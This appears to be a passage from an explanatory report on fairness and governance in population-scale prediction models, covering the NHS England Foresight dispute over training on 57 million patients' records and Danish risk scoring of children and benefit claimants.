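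The team also examined which diagnoses the models relied on. Cancer predicted a future hospital stay more strongly among non-Western patients than among Dutch ones. The researchers suggest that non-Western patients may take part in screening less often, so doctors find their cancers later. If so, a single weight for cancer for both groups would be too low for non-Western patients. But cancer contributed less to the model's missed cases among non-Western patients than among Dutch ones, the opposite of what one would expect from this explanation, possibly because fewer non-Western patients had a cancer diagnosis.

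In Norway, *Prediction of Oswestry Disability Index and Numeric Rating Scale scores* found a clearer bias in models that predict how much patients will improve after back surgery. The models consistently underestimated improvement in patients whose first language was not Norwegian. Among patients with a narrowed spinal canal, the average error was −4.3 points on a disability scale for non-native speakers and 0.3 for native speakers. A surgeon who relied on these predictions might advise some non-native speakers against an operation that would have helped them.

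The results do not always favour the majority. *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes* studied American patients with heart failure. For one type of heart failure, the model's rate of missed cases for Black patients was 78 percent of the rate for white patients. This fell just outside the accepted range of 80 to 125 percent, so the researchers treated it as a disparity to correct, even though it favoured Black patients.

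Ganna and other researchers are now planning a much larger comparison involving DelFI, a 2024 model that predicts which diseases people will get and when. Uppsala University's *fAIrHEALTH* reports that DelFI is less useful for ethnic minorities, families with low incomes and people outside big cities, and warns that health gaps would widen if hospitals used it today. The project page gives no figures for these differences, which it attributes to training data that come mostly from richer, white people. That explanation is less convincing for a register covering a whole country, where short records, missing diagnoses and small numbers of people seem more likely causes.

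NordForsk's *Ethical and computational evaluation of fairness in AI models*, the funder's description of the project, says the researchers will use records of all adults over 40 in Estonia, Finland and Denmark, and later Sweden. They will test predictions of breast cancer, colorectal cancer, heart attacks and strokes, and death from COVID-19, and compare them across nine characteristics, including country of birth, education, disability and living in the countryside. With more than 23 million people, the project should be able to measure gaps that the Dutch study was too small to confirm.

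### What the remedies can and cannot fix

A national register already includes all residents, so researchers cannot add more people to reduce the unequal errors. Changing the mix of people in the training data did not help in the Dutch study. Parsons and colleagues trained a model on 13,592 patients from each group, leaving out most of the Dutch patients, and the gap in missed cases went from 1.6 to 1.8 points.

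More information about each person can work better. When Zink and colleagues added self-reported conditions to the model, recall for people who had trouble affording care rose from 58 to 69 percent, and the gap largely disappeared. Adding only information about who had good access to care made little difference. Using self-reported conditions reduces privacy, because the people with the thinnest records would have to disclose more about their health. Most health services also do not collect this information.

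Reweighting makes errors in a small group count for more during training. In the example of night work, counting errors for the group's members 99 times as much as errors for others would move the model's single weight for night work to a compromise that fits neither group. Reweighting therefore works best if the model can also learn different patterns for different groups. Smolyak (2024), in *Maximizing Predictive Performance for Small Subgroups*, proposes a form of regression that learns from everyone but allows some weights to differ for the small group.

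Recalibration corrects the probabilities after training. If a model gives a group an average risk of 1 percent and 2 percent of its members die, the developer can raise the group's scores until they average 2 percent. The intensive care study recommended recalibration for Black patients and for patients of other or unknown race, whose predicted risks were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. Recalibration makes a score mean the same thing in each group, but it usually doesn't change how people are ranked within a group, so it cannot identify a woman whose heart operation is missing from the register.

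A developer can also set a separate cut-off for each group. Suppose a model has a recall of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent in a group of 10,000 people, of whom 100 die. A lower cut-off might raise the recall to 80 percent and the false-alarm rate to 10 percent. The model would then identify 20 more of the people who die but produce 495 more false alarms, or about 25 for each extra person identified. That may be acceptable if the follow-up is a blood test, but not if it is a risky procedure. Separate cut-offs also require the user to know each person's group, and two people with the same score could be treated differently because they belong to different groups.

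The strongest objection to many of these methods is that they can equalise results by making them worse for the group that had better ones. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and give the example of a model that misses more lung cancers in Black patients than in white ones. The developer can first lower the cut-off for Black patients to find more of their cancers. If a gap remains, relabelling some high-risk white patients as low risk can close it, but this would leave more white patients untreated without benefiting any Black patient.

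Few developers would do this deliberately, but software does it when they ask for equal recall and the highest possible accuracy. Accuracy falls least when the software changes the predictions the model is least sure about, since many of them are wrong anyway. Both groups contain such predictions, so the software adds flags in one group and removes them in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two widely used fairness toolkits and found this pattern in both. In a test of reweighting on German credit data, for instance, results improved for women and got worse for men.

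Fairness reports often hide the loss because they give only the difference between groups. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* describes a model of heart disease risk that its developers had trained to behave similarly across groups. Among people who developed the disease, the distance between men's and women's scores fell from 0.0167 to 0.0059, while racial differences barely changed. These numbers do not show whether the scores became more accurate for women, less accurate for men, or both. The heart failure study has the same problem, because a developer could bring the ratio into the accepted range either by finding more white patients or by missing more Black ones.

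Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum recall for every group instead. A health service could set it at 75 percent and then choose the most accurate model that meets it. If recall was 80 percent in one group and 60 percent in another, the developer would have to raise it in the second and would have no reason to lower it in the first. Raising recall normally causes more false alarms, so a minimum recall suits check-ups better than investigations, where the limit should apply to false alarms.

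A minimum does not remove the conflict when places are scarce. If a hospital has only 1,000 scans, offering more to one group leaves fewer for another. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that benefit no one else, so their objection does not rule out this redistribution. Someone still has to decide how many missed cases to accept in one group in order to find more in another.

The Nordic and Estonian project, which runs until the end of 2028, plans to ask the public about this choice. It will show 1,500 volunteers pairs of imaginary health tools, such as one that helps many people but is unfair to a few and another that helps fewer people but treats everyone more equally. Ganna is also leading the development of a national health model for Finland, which has nearly five million euros for its first three years. According to the University of Helsinki's *Rise to Challenge funding for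 building the world’s first nationwide foundation model*, it will predict the risk of more than 200 conditions for every living person in the country.

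## Foresight in England: a dispute over training on 57 million people's records

Foresight is a generative model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history. In May 2025 researchers announced that they were training it on the records of about 57 million people in England. NHS England, which runs the country's health service, paused the project within a month. Doctors had complained that the training data included records from family doctors that were collected for COVID-19 research. They did not allege that the model had leaked a record or harmed a patient. The dispute is about who may decide to train a model on a whole population's records, and what patients who object can do.

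### From two hospital trusts to a whole country

Researchers at King's College London and University College London first built Foresight from hospital records. *Foresight* (2024), published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, tested a version that combined coded data with the free text of medical notes. *UK AI 2025* (2025), a presentation by a team member, says this version was trained on data from 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital.

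The national version used records of far more people, with less detail about each. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes a dataset of over 10 billion events of more than 40,000 types, including admissions, diagnoses and medications, from November 2018 to December 2023. The dataset had no clinical notes, laboratory results or scans. The team worked inside NHS England's secure research environment. Amazon Web Services and Databricks provided the computing power, but neither company had access to the data or the model. The project used Meta's language model Llama 2, according to *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025).

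Like Delphi-2M, Foresight can estimate the chance of any event in its vocabulary. Becaris Publishing reports that the team was evaluating it on more than 1,000 outcomes, including death within a year. King’s College London's announcement of 7 May, *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025), lists earlier treatment of high-risk groups and better planning of services as hoped-for benefits, but gives no accuracy figures.

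### The complaint and the pause

The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) run a joint committee on the computer systems of general practitioners (GPs), or family doctors. In May, the committee wrote to NHS England to question whether the project was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* quotes David Wrigley of the BMA as saying that doctors had not known about this use of their data. The committee asked NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and to stop processing the data in the meantime.

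In early June NHS England agreed to pause the project while its own data protection officer reviewed it. It also defended its safeguards in Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), saying that approved researchers had worked only inside the secure environment, that staff checked all results before they left it, and that a group representing GPs had reviewed the data sharing agreement. In July the campaign group medConfidential set out a much longer list of objections for the ICO in *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025).

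### Where the case stands in late 2026

The project is still paused. In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint, which medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* quotes at length. Before the pause, they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training set, and had begun to measure its accuracy, but they had not yet asked to export any results. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) adds that nobody has submitted the project for fresh approval. The campaigners conclude that the benefits announced in 2025 had no published evidence behind them. This is correct, although the pause also stopped the team from producing any.

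The ICO investigated Foresight, but its report is apparently not public. ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an entry in its log of information requests, shows that it withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the project. The fullest account comes from medConfidential, which had complained to the ICO and is fiercely critical of the project's leaders. medConfidential says the ICO held NHS England responsible for the data and accepted that Foresight was a COVID-19 project, but found that it had not followed NHS England's rules. The group mentions no fine or order. Its account is a second-hand summary from one side and therefore weak evidence of what the ICO decided, so the legal questions remain largely open.

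### Was a general model COVID-19 research?

The doctors' main complaint is about purpose limitation, the rule against reusing data for an incompatible purpose. Foresight used a dataset that, according to medConfidential, NHS England began to collect in 2020 for COVID-19 purposes only, covering the coded GP history of every patient who had not opted out.

NHS England describes the model's aim as predicting health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic". The researchers had tested it on direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes. This is a reasonable defence, because the pandemic's consequences include heart attacks after COVID-19 and cancers that went undiagnosed during lockdowns, and predicting these requires the rest of the patient's history.

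"Indirect" has no obvious limit, because the pandemic disrupted almost every kind of care. Training also went beyond COVID-19. The network learned to predict whichever event came next, so it learned about diabetes and hip replacements as well. Only the questions that researchers put to the finished model could be limited to the pandemic. NHS England can enforce that limit while it controls the model, but limiting the questions is a weaker promise than collecting data for COVID-19 purposes only. The May announcement said the researchers were also exploring how to expand the model's scope "responsibly".

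medConfidential says the organisations involved barely mentioned the COVID-19 limit until the complaint and then edited their web pages to stress it. King's page, dated 7 May, states the limit twice, though well below the passages about heart attacks and prevention. Unless King's added those lines later, the accusation is overstated for that page.

medConfidential's *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you* reports that in March 2026 the health secretary signed a direction allowing UK Biobank to receive data from the pandemic GP dataset, which is another way to widen the data's permitted uses. The group considers this a broken promise because GPs had no choice. But a minister took this decision openly and can be held accountable for it, whereas GPs learned about Foresight after the training had started.

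### Who could approve it?

Each GP practice is the data controller for its own patients' records (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*), which means it decides why and how they are used and is legally responsible for them. Once NHS England held a copy, practices no longer decided on each use. Instead, NHS England promised in its published procedure that a Profession Advisory Group, with members from the BMA and the RCGP, would review applications involving GP data.

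NHS England says this group reviewed the agreement, and the doctors say they knew nothing about Foresight. Both statements can be true. Official minutes quoted by medConfidential show that the group discussed the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021. The agreement covered research on COVID-19 and heart disease, and many separate projects ran under it. By the time Foresight began in 2023, a board at the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the research charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), was approving individual projects itself.

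On 5 June 2025 NHS England ended this delegated approval and sent HDR UK's pending projects to its own independent advisers. According to medConfidential, the advisers did not at first support most of these projects, which HDR UK's board had already approved. The applicants then rewrote their proposals. This suggests that the board was more lenient than the normal process, but it does not show how the advisers would have judged Foresight, which they never formally assessed. The Advisory Group on Data's *AGD minutes 7th August 2025* (2025) record only spoken updates on Foresight.

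The organisations also gave different answers about who was responsible, so a patient who wanted to object would have struggled to find out whom to write to. Advisory Group on Data's *AGD minutes 12th June 2025* (2025) name HDR UK as the applicant and several universities, including Imperial and King's, as the data controllers. The ICO reportedly named NHS England. medConfidential argues that HDR UK acted as a controller too, and points out that the preprint lists HDR UK as the first contact for people who want the data. HDR UK's own procedure is better evidence, because it states that the board "decides whether each project is approved", whereas an office can receive applications without deciding them.

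### Did removing names make consent unnecessary?

DESIblitz, a news site, quotes an NHS England spokesperson as saying that the data were anonymised, so the model "is not using personal data and GDPR would therefore not apply". (The UK kept its own version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation after Brexit.) The spokesperson's claim fits badly with NHS England's statement to Pulse that its data protection officer was conducting a review after the doctors had asked for confirmation that the project upheld GDPR principles.

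The claim that the data are anonymous is also doubtful. medConfidential says that NHS England replaced names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a code but left every other field unchanged and all of a patient's events linked. The ICO's guidance treats such pseudonymised data as personal. The group gives the example of a woman who has given birth three times, whose combination of delivery dates is almost certainly unique. In the Australian Medicare release, even approximate dates of childbirth were enough to single out many mothers.

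NHS England's better argument is that its secure environment makes such facts much harder to use. In an earlier case reported by HSJ, the ICO found that NHS Digital had followed the regulator's anonymisation code when it processed hospital data. But the ICO added that the code was only a guide and that each organisation had to judge for itself whether its data were anonymous.

Even if the records were personal data, NHS England would not necessarily have needed each patient's consent. Data protection law also allows processing for tasks in the public interest, including research with suitable safeguards, and the Danish and Dutch register models did not rely on individual consent either. Kamila Hawthorne, chair of the RCGP, nevertheless referred to patients' permission in the college's statement (RCGP, 2025). The doctors have a stronger argument when they say that the data was used beyond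 the agreed scope and without the agreed review.

### Which opt-outs counted

Patients in England can tell their GP practice not to share their records for purposes other than their own care, or they can register a national opt-out from the use of confidential patient information for research and planning. According to DESIblitz, the NHS said that people who had opted out through their GP practice would not be included in Foresight, but that other opt-outs did not apply because the data were "de-identified".

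The wording leaves some doubt about hospital records, which do not come from GP practices. The announcement used 57 million for both the number of people in the data and the population of England, which would leave almost no room for exclusions. medConfidential's 2026 posts give 55 million.

medConfidential adds that the pandemic gave NHS England a second, legitimate reason to disregard the national opt-out. That reason would disappear if Foresight was not really COVID-19 research, and NHS England would then depend entirely on its claim that the data were not identifiable. The researchers could not have corrected a mistake, because NHS England alone decides whether the opt-out applies and does not tell them who has registered one. Someone who used the national opt-out to stay out of medical research could therefore have been in the training data without knowing it.

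### Full coverage, minorities and rare diseases

The researchers argue that a model must be trained on the whole population's records to work for everyone. Chris Tomlinson of University College London, who co-leads the project, said in King's College London's announcement that national data represent minorities and people with rare diseases, whom research often leaves out.

This argument is strong for rare diseases. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 has about 570 patients in a population of 57 million, about 57 in a 10 percent sample and about one in a sample of 100,000. The Dutch fertility models improved little with samples larger than 100,000 people, but they predicted a common outcome for an average resident. A model could learn almost nothing about this disease from a sample of that size.

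Full population coverage does not guarantee that a model is fair. The British Heart Foundation's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* claims that data on the entire population allow "unbiased predictions", but the Finnish mortality model had unequal errors even though its data covered roughly the whole population. Researchers also need reliable ethnicity data to check for such errors. medConfidential says that NHS England compiled an improved ethnicity dataset during the pandemic, but that the preprint does not list it among the data used.

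Opt-outs reduce coverage, and their effect depends on who opts out. Suppose that 10,000 people have similar medical histories, that 200 of them die within a year, and that 1,000 opt out before training:

| Risk among people who opt out | Deaths among the 1,000 who opt out | Deaths among the 9,000 who stay | Risk the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the others | 20 | 180 | 2.0% |
| Higher | 60 | 140 | 1.6% |
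| Lower | 5 | 195 | 2.2% |

In the first row, the opt-outs only make the estimate somewhat less precise, which matters little unless the group is small. In the second, the model underestimates the group's true risk of 2 percent by about a fifth, and collecting more records from people who stay would not correct this. The error arises only if those who opt out differ in ways that the remaining records do not show. For instance, if everyone who opted out had a recorded psychiatric diagnosis, the model could still learn their risk from patients with the same diagnosis who stayed, provided there were enough of them.

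NHS England and the researchers published no figures on who had opted out when they presented Foresight, so their statements do not show which row is closest. Other evidence suggests that some groups are less willing to share data than others. Populist voters, for example, seemed to be underrepresented in the Dutch survey panel. But joining a panel takes effort, whereas an opt-out system includes everyone who does nothing, so it usually loses fewer people. A Health Foundation survey reported by THIIS found that 57 percent of the public would share personal health data for NHS AI. If the NHS asked each patient for consent and only those people agreed, the data would exclude more than two fifths of the population.

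Ignoring opt-outs can also reduce coverage in the long run. In July 2026, according to Pulse, the BMA wrote that it would help GPs remind patients of their right to opt out if it saw evidence that data was being used improperly. The letter mainly concerned the American company Palantir, but the BMA could respond the same way to any project that surprises GPs.

### Opting out after training

An opt-out registered today removes a person's record from future copies of the data but does not change a model already trained on that record. No particular parameter holds one patient's contribution, so the only sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without that patient's record, which is expensive if patients opt out every day.

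Two other arrangements would take less computation. A developer could retrain once a year and leave out everyone who had objected by then, so each objection would take effect after a known delay. The developer could also divide patients among ten smaller models and average their predictions. When someone opted out, only one of the ten would need retraining, though each would have learned from fewer patients with rare diseases. Both methods require the developer to keep a record of whose data went into which model.

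They also require control over every copy. medConfidential understands that Foresight remains in a locked folder inside NHS England's environment, so NHS England could delete it or have it retrained. That would be impossible if thousands of people had downloaded the model. The group also says that the team had not assessed how to prove that the model contained no personal data. Tests on hospital models found only faint traces of individual patients, so one person's late opt-out might make no measurable difference, but nobody has published such a test for Foresight.

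Opting out of training would also not stop a doctor from running Foresight on a patient's history if the NHS one day used the model in clinics. Patients who object to being scored would need a separate right to refuse it.

### Asking the public

Public contributors at the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre helped to review and approve the project, and one said in the announcement that people should know how their health data are used. A few contributors can improve a proposal and raise questions that researchers overlook, but they cannot give permission for 57 million others, most of whom had no way of knowing that the project was under consideration.

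The 57 percent support in the Health Foundation's survey is not permission either, because the question was about NHS AI in general, not about whether the NHS may reuse records collected during an emergency. An opt-out exists for people like the remaining 43 percent. Public support for whole-population training counts for more if people who disagree can opt out and the NHS announces the project before training starts.

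The affair has made officials more aware of this. NHS England's *Steering group minutes August 2025* (2025) record that a public engagement group brought up the Foresight case when discussing plans to link data across government departments. The *NDG annual report 2024-25* (2025), from the National Data Guardian, the official who advises on the use of patient data, warns that digital projects without public trust risk setbacks and abandonment. Ali describes a proposal to move control over patient records from clinicians to politicians, which would remove the kind of check that stopped Foresight.

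A project can give practices a chance to object before it uses their records, even if it doesn't ask every patient. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) used the pseudonymised records of 2,125,549 people in Cheshire and Merseyside, also without individual consent. But the local programme informed the practices responsible for the records, which were the data controllers and could withdraw their patients from the study. Individual patients still had no direct choice, and a regional study is easier to explain than a national model.

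## Danish authorities' risk scores for families and benefit claimants

Foresight and life2vec have so far been used only in research, but Danish authorities have worked on other tools that score residents from administrative records, and have applied some of them to real cases. None of these tools used life2vec, and all were much simpler than deep learning models (one was a formula with nine variables). They still show what can happen in Denmark, where life2vec was developed, when an authority must decide what to do with a prediction about a named child or benefit claimant.

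### Gladsaxe: looking for vulnerable children before anyone reports them

In 2016 staff in Gladsaxe, a municipality of about 70,000 people near Copenhagen, noticed that they often did not identify children in difficulty until they were 8 to 12, although several departments had seen warning signs earlier. In *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services*, Ratner and Schrøder quote an example from the head of child protection. The job centre was the first to learn that a long-term unemployed woman was pregnant but had no routine for passing this on. The municipality therefore planned to link the departments' records and use an algorithm to find children aged six or under who might be at risk.

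Kristensen's *Hvorfor Gladsaxemodellen fejlede* ("Why the Gladsaxe model failed", 2022) reconstructs the project from the municipality's documents and 13 interviews. Staff had chosen 44 possible risk indicators, including support from educational psychologists. Ratner and Schrøder also mention parents' unemployment, substance abuse, and missed appointments with a dentist or health visitor.

Most accounts describe the model as a points system. Eticas Foundation, citing AlgorithmWatch, lists 3,000 points for mental illness, 1,000 for a missed doctor's appointment, 500 for unemployment and 300 for a missed dentist's appointment. Kristensen says this was a misunderstanding. He says the municipality planned a decision tree to calculate which combinations of indicators were most strongly linked to later problems, and to give the risk for groups of children as percentages. His account relies on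 people who had a reason to defend the project. But Eticas Foundation also says the state would have taken children into custody in advance, which does not match the planned procedure. A caseworker was to check each flagged case and either delete it or ask the family for consent to offer help. If the family refused, the caseworker would delete the case.

The municipality could not legally merge these records without residents' consent. Its council voted 24 to 1 to apply for an exemption under a scheme for experiments in local government. The interior ministry refused the application in December 2017, saying it preferred to change the law for all municipalities. The new data protection act of May 2018 did not make that change.

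By then the government had cited Gladsaxe's plan in its programme against "ghettos", its term for certain areas with many immigrants. Newspapers compared the plan to surveillance in East Germany and China. In December 2018 thieves stole four computers from the town hall, one of which held a spreadsheet with about 20,000 personal numbers. The theft was unrelated to the project, but a governing party withdrew its support, and the municipality shelved the unfinished model early in 2019. The criticism of the model was therefore about harms it might have caused.

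Gladsaxe kept looking for these families without an algorithm. Its director for children told Kristensen that a team of four had already supported several hundred families and that none had refused. This is the municipality's own assessment, but it suggests that much of the benefit did not depend on linking everyone's records.

Ratner and Schrøder studied all four Danish attempts to use algorithms in child protection and found that none had been fully implemented. Two municipalities that started after the Gladsaxe dispute chose narrower tasks. One tested a program that searched incoming emails for urgent reports about children, but its accuracy was low and caseworkers did not trust it. The other used a program to find such reports in a mailbox. Caseworkers in the fourth attempt went further and used its scores in real children's cases.

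### A nine-variable score for reports about children

Danish municipalities must assess every notification of concern about a child within 24 hours. In 2019 they received 138,088 notifications about 79,024 children, roughly 6 percent of the country's children. Researchers from Aarhus University and VIA University College developed a tool called Decision Support to help with these assessments, and the municipalities of Silkeborg and Hjørring tested it on 208 cases between November 2018 and February 2019.

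Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024) obtained the formula through a freedom of information request and audited it in *Failing Our Youngest*. The developers declined to share their code or evaluation results, and the auditors had no access to the training data, so they examined the developers' method and calculated scores for invented children, changing one fact at a time.

The developers trained the tool on about 120,000 notifications from 2014 and 2015. They counted a child as maltreated if, within 180 days, the authorities placed the child outside the home, received a severe notification or started a preventive measure. A statistical procedure selected nine of almost 300 variables: the child's age, two counts of recent notifications, three types of severe notification, recent interventions, and placements over one and five years. The tool multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the results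 and converts the total into a score from 1 to 10.

The training data came from Statistics Denmark, which may not send personal data back for use in decisions about individuals. But a short formula fitted to this data contains no personal data, and a municipality can apply it to its own records. The rule therefore did not stop researchers from using the registers to build a tool for scoring named children.

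### How age dominated the score

In the formula, each year of age adds about 0.011 to the total, and a report of physical or sexual abuse adds about 0.148, so being 13 years older raises the total about as much as a report of abuse. Hansen and colleagues found that a 17-year-old with no history would score 8, while a newborn whose parents were reported for substance abuse would score 6.

A case from the pilot suggests that the difference was even larger. A two-year-old reported for suspected neglect scored 1, which the formula can produce only if the current notification is left out of the counts of recent notifications. The audit included it. Applying the published formula both ways gives these scores:

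| Child with no earlier notifications | Current notification counted | Current notification not counted |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn, parent's substance abuse | 6 | 4 |
| One-year-old, physical or sexual abuse | 8 | 6 |
| Two-year-old, suspected neglect | 2 | 1 |
| 12-year-old, skipping school | 7 | 5 |
| 17-year-old, skipping school | 9 | 8 |

In both columns, a 17-year-old who skips school scores higher than a one-year-old reported as a victim of abuse.

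The audit found no research showing that older children face a higher risk of maltreatment, but it did find that the authorities receive more notifications about older children, who can tell a teacher what happened to them, and place more of them outside the home. The tool may therefore have predicted the authorities' actions reasonably well, but those actions are a poor measure of which children are in danger. Poorer families could face the same problem, because the tool may have treated municipal support as a sign of maltreatment, while wealthy families can pay for support privately and leave no record.

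The 1-to-10 scale could also mislead caseworkers. The developers set the cut-offs to put a tenth of cases in each category, so a score of 10 is a rank, not a probability. Because the formula's variables are measured from their averages, its constant of 0.1175 should be close to the average outcome, which implies that about 12 percent of notifications led to one of the three recorded events. The top category starts at 0.237, so a child with a score of 10 might have had only about a one-in-four chance of such an event.

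### Errors in the tool's evaluation, and in the audit

Hansen and colleagues criticise the developers for standardising the variables before separating the training data from the test data, because this lets information from the test data into training. They cite research in which comparable errors had inflated AUC by up to 0.35. The criticism is correct in principle, but the effect here was probably tiny, since the averages of 120,000 cases hardly change when 30 percent of them are removed. A more serious problem would arise if notifications about the same child appeared in both sets. It is unclear from the documentation whether the developers prevented this.

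An earlier version of the tool had an AUC of about 0.75. According to the audit, this may be too optimistic because about 70 percent of children in the data had a bad outcome. The 70 percent figure is doubtful because it comes from comparing the children reported during 2015 with all children receiving preventive support at the end of the year, many of whom may have started earlier or never been reported. It also conflicts with the 12 percent implied by the formula. Even if the figure were correct, it would not make the AUC too optimistic, because AUC does not depend on the base rate.

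These weaknesses in the audit do not affect its finding on age, which anyone can check with the formula, but they mean that nobody outside the project knows how accurate the tool was.

The developers later replaced the formula with gradient-boosted trees and reported an AUC of about 0.84. *Forvaltningsretlig legalitetskontrol* (2022), a legal review of the project, describes plans for a second pilot followed by a randomised trial. Government lawyers twice concluded that testing on real cases was legal, according to Ratner and Schrøder, but a specialist in administrative law disagreed. The researchers decided that the legal basis was too uncertain, so they limited further tests to workshops with artificial data. The families in the first pilot had not been told that an algorithm was scoring their children's cases. It is not known whether any child was harmed because of a score.

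### Udbetaling Danmark's fraud models

Udbetaling Danmark, the agency that pays out most Danish benefits, uses such models in its daily work. Its data unit links records on residence, family, income, tax, housing, health and travel to produce a list of people to investigate, which officials call a "wonder list". The Pulitzer Center quotes the unit's head, Annika Jacobsen, as saying, "I'm here to catch cheaters." About 2.4 million people, half of Denmark's adults, receive some kind of benefit.

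By 2019 the agency had up to 60 models. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) describes four of them, for which the organisation had obtained partly blacked-out documents:

| Model | What the agency is looking for | Method | Known inputs include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious employment | Sham jobs used to claim maternity benefit | Learns from about 30 known fraud cases | Pay rise before leave, employer owned by family |
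| Unusual sickness absence | Suspicious patterns of sick leave | Looks for unusual records | Blacked out |
| Really single | Claimants who may secretly have a partner | Looks for unusual records | Income, size of home, time in the area |
| Model abroad | Claimants who may have left Denmark | Learns from known cases | Citizenship, travel, property, bank account |

The "really single" model has no examples of fraud to learn from. It uses an isolation forest, a method that repeatedly splits the records at random, for instance into larger and smaller homes. A record that ends up alone after only a few splits counts as unusual, but that doesn't necessarily mean the household is committing fraud. Amnesty International argues that the method could single out migrants, disabled people and others whose living arrangements differ from those of most Danes. The "fictitious employment" model has only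 thirty cases to learn from, which is very few, and they include only the kinds of fraud that the agency had already detected.

The clearest objection is to "model abroad", which measures the strength of a person's ties to other countries. The agency gives priority to people with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Amnesty International considers this direct discrimination by nationality and ethnicity. The agency has a legitimate reason to check whether claimants still live in Denmark, but a foreign passport is weak evidence that someone has moved away. Recent travel or a home abroad would be more relevant.

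Amnesty International did not measure whether the models flag minorities more often, or wrongly flag them more often. It asked for the data, but the agency refused, saying that it did not hold demographic data and that it continually overwrote its list of high-risk cases. The report therefore shows that the models use inputs that could lead to discrimination, but not how many people they affected. Dutch auditors were able to test the student grant checks because Statistics Netherlands supplied group totals, and Statistics Denmark could presumably do the same.

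In its reply, Udbetaling Danmark said that a caseworker reviews each case, so the models make no automated decisions against anyone. It also said that its checks were proportionate, had a clear purpose and complied with Danish and EU law. It rejected Amnesty International's claim that the models might amount to social scoring, a practice banned by the EU's AI Act. The ban took effect in February 2025, but by late 2026 apparently no court or regulator had publicly ruled on whether it covers these models. A Dutch court stopped a comparable fraud detection system, SyRI, in 2020.

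### Does a good prediction justify a decision?

A common defence of such tools is that they predict better than the people who would otherwise decide. Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan reject this as a sufficient reason in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that apply machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision about that person on the result. Their argument has seven premises, and most of them fit the Danish cases:

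| Premise | Danish example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A child's risk score does not show which help would work |
| The recorded outcome may not be the one that matters | Decision Support counted preventive support as maltreatment |
| The training data may not match later cases | Caseworkers used data from 2014 and 2015 to assess children in 2018 |
| Individual lives are hard to predict | An early version of Decision Support had an AUC of about 0.75 |
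| Errors differ between groups, and technical fixes do not settle what is fair | A one-year-old reported as a victim of abuse scores lower than a 17-year-old who skips school |
| People need a way to contest decisions | The law does not require officials to tell claimants that an algorithm flagged them |
| People change their behaviour in response to a measure | A Gladsaxe councillor feared that families would avoid health visitors |

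The first premise matters most for accurate models. Suppose a school system can help 100 pupils. The help would lower the dropout rate from 60 to 58 percent among pupils at highest risk, and from 30 to 20 percent among those at moderate risk. It would therefore prevent two dropouts if given to the first group and ten if given to the second. Selecting pupils by risk would favor the wrong group even if the predictions were perfect, because they contain no information about the effect of the help.

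Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that a system avoids these problems before anyone treats it as legitimate. The usual objection is that human decisions share many of these faults. Caseworkers also judge from incomplete records, make more mistakes about some families than others, and rarely learn how a case would have turned out under a different decision. With 138,088 notifications a year and a 24-hour deadline, some children will wait longer than others whether or not anyone calculates a score. The seven premises therefore justify demanding evidence from a tool's developers, but they do not show that decisions would be better without the tool.

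Fraud models also fit the argument less well than child protection scores because they estimate whether someone is breaking a rule now. An investigator can often check that, but nobody can check in advance whether a child will come to harm within six months.

### Accurate dropout warnings in Wisconsin

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues used nearly ten years of data to test what predictions achieve in practice. They studied Wisconsin's early warning system, which estimates which pupils are likely to drop out, and found that it ranked pupils by risk accurately.

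To measure whether the warnings helped, they compared pupils just above the cut-off for a high-risk label with pupils just below it. The two groups had almost the same predicted risk, so a difference in graduation rates would suggest that the label had made schools act. The label may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but the data were also consistent with no effect.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) suggests a likely reason. Schools received no guidance on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. The result is therefore weak evidence against early warnings that come with an effective programme, but stronger evidence that accurate scores alone achieve little.

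Perdomo and colleagues also questioned whether schools needed individual scores. They estimated that directing help to whole schools could work just as well, because dropping out was so closely linked to a pupil's school and district. This would also be better for privacy, since no pupil would be labelled. Targeting by place would work less well for child abuse, which can happen in any neighbourhood.

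### The case for targeting scarce help

The best case for individual scores is that an agency cannot help everyone and wants to reach the people who need it most. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) studies this problem with mathematical models and data on long-term unemployment in Germany, and compares the value of better predictions with the value of expanding the service.

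A hypothetical example compares improving a predictive model with expanding the support programme that uses it. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 newly unemployed people will be out of work for a very long time, and that an agency has 1,000 places on the programme. Choosing people at random would reach about 100 of those 1,000 people, while using a moderately good model might reach 350. The agency could then improve the model and reach 400, or add 500 places for the next people on the list and reach 475. Improving the model reaches 50 more of them and expansion reaches 125 more, so improving the model is the better investment only if it costs less than 40 percent as much as the expansion.

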